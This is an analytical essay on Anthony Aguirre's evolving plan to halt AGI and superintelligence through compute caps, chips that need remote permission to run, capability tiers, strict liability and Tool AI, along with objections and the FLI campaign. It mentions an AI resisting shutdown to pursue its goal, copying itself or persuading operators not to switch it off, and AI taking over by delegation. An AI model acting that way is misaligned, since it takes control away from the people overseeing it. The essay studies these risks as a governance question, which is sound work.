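Others think giving AI rights would make people safer. The law professor Peter Salib defends this view in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), and Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize argues for property rights in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). On this view, a system that can own things and trade has something to lose from a conflict with people. Aguirre's argument about delegation supports the opposite conclusion, because AI that earns and invests on its own account could take over much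 of the economy without any conflict.

### Objections to the claim that people will lose control

Some critics doubt that AI would seek power. In TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre used the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. Power and resources likewise help with almost any goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions this reasoning and the argument, based on it, that alignment is hard. Power can be useful for many goals, but a system with one of those goals won't necessarily pursue it. A robot could also learn to stop when told.

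If Thorstad is right, alignment may be more tractable than Aguirre thinks, and control need not be as adversarial as he says in *Control Inversion*. But people could still delegate too much to a system with no interest in power, and rival governments could still fight over it. Aguirre also distinguishes safety from control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, he told Clearer Thinking, but the children do not control them. He thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence, people will probably need it to be aligned in order to survive, so progress on alignment would be very good news, even though it would not give people control.

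Another objection is that people would die because of the delay. Aguirre accepts that curing diseases and reversing aging would be very good. He answers that humanity can wait until it is safe, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". He adds that AI below his limit could achieve much of this, though more slowly.

"Almost everyone" leaves out the people who die while waiting. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That seems plausible for a year spent on safety. A fifty-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 37 points, which seems much less plausible. The objection is much stronger against an indefinite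 limit than against a six-month pause. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, as would counting any lives that less powerful AI saved in the meantime.

A third group expects AI to spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it will take decades to transform the economy, as earlier technologies did, because organizations change slowly. Aguirre partly agrees. He wrote in *Close the Gates* that inventions often take far longer to reach people than anyone hopes, and that a superintelligence's inventions probably would too, unless people also let it take charge. Slow adoption would weaken his argument about delegation by giving people time to notice what they were giving up. It would do less to reduce the risk of a fight between great powers, since one system in one laboratory could be enough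 to start it.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues against the claims that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the people building it can keep everyone safe. Aguirre rejects both claims too, though he takes the technology more seriously than O'Sullivan does.

Some people who build AI accept that humans will lose control and think it could turn out well. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who believes nobody can stop superintelligence now and expects it to rule over people permanently. He does not prefer this outcome, but he fears extinction more. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied that he or the company supports it.

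Aguirre does not rule out a handover forever. In *Keep The Future Human* he writes that people may eventually choose to build systems that are less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors". But he thinks humanity as a whole should make that decision, and only after it has learned how to do so safely.

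## What does he want done, and has the plan held up?

Every version of Aguirre's paper since November 2023 has included a plan for stopping AGI. He calls the threshold developers should not cross "the Gate", and he wants governments to enforce it by limiting how much computation is used to train an AI system and how fast the system can run. The first three versions were titled *Close the Gates*. The fourth, *Keep The Future Human*, is much longer, redefines what to forbid, and adds other ways to enforce the ban.

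| Version | What he would forbid | Training cap (FLOP) | Speed cap (FLOP per second) | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 and February 2024 | Superhuman general-purpose AI | About 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | Compute caps, a treaty and a UN agency |
| September 2024 | Superhuman general-purpose AI | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁶ | The same, plus licenses |
| March 2025 | Superintelligence, and AGI without safety guarantees | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | The same, plus liability, risk tiers and Tool AI |

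Aguirre raised his proposed training cap a hundredfold in sixteen months. In 2023 he set it near GPT-4's level, so the leading companies would have had to stop roughly where they were. The 2025 cap was higher than any company's largest training run by then. Companies could accept it more easily because they would not have to give up any existing model, but it allowed training runs about fifty times the size of GPT-4's.

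### Four stages

Aguirre wants to limit computation because officials can count it and because, like enriched uranium, it is scarce in large amounts. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the chips, and a few firms such as NVIDIA design them. A government that can regulate these companies does not need to watch everyone who owns a computer.

The plan in *Close the Gates* starts with the US government asking companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips to stop all training runs above the cap indefinitely. Aguirre expected most of them to comply, even if they complained.

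Within about a year, the government would require companies to register any run above a small fraction of the cap. A remote "custodian", which could be the chipmaker, would have to regularly give chips in large clusters permission to keep working. The custodian would report how much computation those chips had done, and officials would compare the total with the registry to find unregistered runs.

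In the third stage, the United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would sign a treaty and set up a UN agency to do the same job internationally. Members would use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries that stayed out. In the last stage, the chips would report directly to the agency and also need its permission to run. If a company broke the cap, the agency could refuse permission and the chips would stop, which is how the off switch would work.

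Some of this technology is already in common use, such as the feature that lets owners lock a stolen phone remotely. *Keep The Future Human* describes how officials could also check where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the sender. Several custodians could share the off switch. If a chip needed permission from three out of five, any three could shut it down by refusing.

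Aguirre made the plan more flexible as he revised it. By September 2024, it allowed the UN agency to lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, as well as raise it, and allowed the United States to lift its own pause if other countries refused to follow.

### What the new definition fixes

By 2025 Aguirre saw two problems with describing AI as "human-level". People vary widely in ability, so there is no single human level, and AI is far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. He also pointed to reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue.

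Aguirre defines AGI by its combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. This lets him permit AI that is superhuman at one thing. AlphaFold and self-driving cars are both highly intelligent in his sense but narrow, though the cars are also autonomous. A compute cap can't make this distinction, because it treats a very large weather model the same as an equally large model that runs a company.

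The definition also gives regulators a criterion besides computation. Aguirre proposes regulating AI systems in tiers, based on how many of the three properties they have. A system strong in only one needs no approval for training. A developer training a system strong in two must register it, and before releasing it must pass independent audits and present a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is low enough. For a system strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts. Before releasing such a system, the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and build in an off switch that nobody can remove. Any system above the compute caps is forbidden until governments agree to lift the caps.

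The 2025 plan would ban only AGI that nobody can show to be safe, which for now may mean all AGI.

Aguirre's examples show how quickly systems move up the tiers. He rated GPT-4 strong only in generality. He listed o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024, as strong in intelligence, and it was also general. Today's leading models also work autonomously for long stretches, so they probably belong in the AGI tier, although they fall short of full AGI.

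Autonomy is the hardest of the three to keep out. Aguirre admits that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily turn into an agent. His tiers therefore count a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so. That closes a loophole, but a company selling a passive question-answering model may then have to meet the rules for AGI.

### Liability and licenses

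Aguirre notes that the European Union took about three and a half years to get its AI Act from proposal to law. Until regulation is in place, he wants legislators to make companies strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, so that a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could pursue any of the responsible companies for the full amount. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop a dangerous project.

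A company could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. It would then be liable only if it was at fault, as most companies are now. Aguirre hopes companies will respond by not building full AGI until they can make it safe.

This might work well for harms that a company could afford to pay for. It would do much less to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the owners can't lose more than they have. Aguirre agrees that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks and that licensing eventually has to take over.

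Licensing was also the main policy he described to Filan in February 2025, when he was speaking for FLI. Developers of frontier AI would need a license, with stricter requirements for more powerful systems and almost none for light or narrow ones. For models at the time, he wanted a disinterested third party to carry out or check safety tests and approve each model before release. He said companies already tested their models, but it was unclear what would happen if they found something dangerous. He compared the idea to the rules for airplanes, cars and drugs.

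FLI called for an immediate pause on AGI development, which is stricter than the essay's tiers, which would let a developer train AGI with prior approval. On superintelligence, the two positions are nearly the same, since both include something like provable safety guarantees as a precondition. Aguirre did not mention compute caps to Filan, though he said FLI was funding research on securing and governing computation.

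### Tool AI

Aguirre wants companies to build Tool AI instead, meaning capable AI that stays under human control because it doesn't combine all three properties at a high level. The chapter on this alternative in Keep the Future Human, *Engineering the future*, says that people have to make the important decisions and that any autonomous part needs a guarantee that limits what it can do. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, like those engineers provide for other dangerous machines.

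He proposes combining such tools to make them more powerful. Several limited models and some ordinary software could work together on a problem, passing results to each other in a form people can read. The combined system might be very capable even though no part came close to AGI. Narrow systems can also take far less computation to train. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

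Aguirre looks to mathematical proof for the strongest guarantees. A programmer can already prove that a short program has a simple property, such as always obeying a shutdown command, and Aguirre expected AI to make this possible for much larger programs. AI has since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. But somebody still has to state precisely what the proof should show. The requirement that a person can always switch the system off is easier to state for a program than for an agent that can copy itself or persuade its operator not to shut it down.

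Asked whether people can manage Tool AI, he answers "a clear…maybe". He expects it to displace many workers, and suggests a universal basic income or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. He also wants strict limits on publishing powerful models, because anyone who downloads one can usually remove its safeguards.

The bigger difficulty is commercial. *Keep The Future Human* describes AGI as the ultimate automation technology for companies, since it would replace workers instead of helping them. If replacing workers is more profitable, companies won't choose Tool AI on their own, so its adoption depends on the caps and the liability rules.

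### Does the cap still work?

A cap on computation only indirectly limits what a model can do, which is what Aguirre cares about. In a note to *Close the Gates*, he cited a study that found the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If general AI improved as fast, he wrote, a compute limit would not be useful for very long.

At that rate, a developer who stayed at the cap for three years could then build a model that would have taken about 16 times as much computation at the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a sixfold gain each year, or 216-fold over three years. To offset that, the UN agency would have to cut the cap from 10²⁷ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁴, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

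Something like this has already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models used less than a tenth of the computation Aguirre's 2025 cap allows, and would have been legal even under his September 2024 cap.

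At Ho and colleagues' rate, algorithms improved about 23-fold between March 2025 and December 2026. A model trained now with just under 10²⁶ operations would match one that needed about 2.3 × 10²⁷ when Aguirre published the essay, more than twice his cap. At the slower rate, it would match one trained then with half the cap. At either rate, the cap, which he set to leave some room above the best models of early 2025, no longer corresponds to the same level of danger.

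In the cap's defense, Aguirre counts more computation than is usual, including what is used to prepare data and to train any larger model that a smaller one learned from, so some models would have higher totals under his rules. He also wrote in 2025 that a cap was unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it was quite low, and he relied on it mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence.

But efficiency gains matter most in a runaway. If AI systems start finding better algorithms, each new model can be more capable than the last without using more computation. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it might slow a runaway. However, Aguirre's training cap applies to each model separately, and a company could run thousands of small experiments without exceeding it.

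The speed cap has a similar problem. Aguirre calculated that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to keep up with human thought. Reasoning models such as o3 do far more computation before they answer, and by his estimate needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve puzzles as fast as a competent person. His 2025 speed cap is also 10²⁰ FLOP per second. It would limit o3 to about human speed, but it would also allow a connected system of some 30,000 GPT-4s, each thinking as fast as a person.

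The compute threshold in the liability plan needs changing as well. Aguirre offers a safe harbor to models that use little computation, and the limit would be at least ten times below the caps. If legislators set that limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, most of Anthropic's 2026 models could qualify on training computation, however autonomous and capable they were. Legislators could drop this safe harbor and keep the others.

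The rest of the plan has held up better. Licensing by capability and strict liability don't depend on a fixed number of operations. With registries and chips that need permission to operate, governments could still see who is training large models and stop a run, as long as they kept lowering the threshold. In 2023 Aguirre suggested that governments would need rules based on risk or capability if computation stopped being a good measure, and the 2025 tiers are largely rules of that kind.

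Measuring capability is hard too. On November 30, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would pick up better algorithms, which a compute cap misses. But Kaplan objected that it is easy to game and leaves out much of what makes models capable. Aguirre chose to count the operations a chip has performed because that number is hard to fake.

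### China and enforcement

The usual objection is that if American companies stop, China will build AGI first. Aguirre answers in Keep the Future Human that a race between the two countries only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first". He thinks each government has to conclude, for its own reasons, that it doesn't want superintelligence, and an agreement can then reassure each side that the other isn't cheating. His precedent is cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which are probably possible but armies have chosen not to create. He admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

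He also thinks the United States can compete without racing to AGI. He proposes an Apollo program for trustworthy AI instead of a "Manhattan project". The program would pay for secure chips, software that engineers can prove secure, and scientific research that uses AI.

His reply is weaker for AGI, which might stay under control and give one side a large military or economic advantage. A government could share all of Aguirre's fears about superintelligence and still want to build AGI first.

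Enforcement gets harder as algorithms improve. Aguirre's stricter rules apply to clusters that can do 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or very roughly a thousand of NVIDIA's H100 chips. To finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days, a country would need about 116,000 such chips working at full speed, and it would struggle to hide them. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, after three years it could get the same result with about 540 chips, which is below his threshold. If they became 2.5 times more efficient each year, it would need about 7,400. An agreement made soon would be much easier to police than one made later, which supports Aguirre's case for hurrying but also suggests that the agreement might not last.

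### From essay to campaign

Aguirre wrote in *Keep The Future Human* that what was missing was political will, and FLI has since sought it from the public. In October 2025 it organized the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

A longer document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), followed. It is dated March, though the campaign group Ekō's signature page, also titled *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dates FLI's copy to January 28. More than forty organizations endorsed it, including FLI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Few of these groups have much to do with AI safety, but they have members who worry about their jobs or their children.

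*Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, reproduces the section on human control. It repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence and requires off switches in powerful systems. It also forbids AI that can copy itself, improve itself without people, or resist shutdown. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development unless it is obvious that people can control them. Most of this is in Aguirre's essay, but the section has no compute cap and doesn't ban AGI by name.

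Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) set a target of one million signatures. On September 16, Scripps News reported that "millions" had backed a demand for human control of AI, with Aguirre speaking for the campaign. The Future of Life Institute lists a Pro-Human Assembly among its 2026 projects. Its home page shows four recent projects. The institute classes three as communications and one, an index that grades AI companies on safety, as policy and research.

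In his essay, Aguirre wanted something close to mathematical proof before anyone builds superintelligence, while the campaign's Declaration requires only a broad consensus among scientists and the public's agreement. Millions of people can support the Declaration without knowing what a FLOP is, but legislators would still have to decide which systems it covers.
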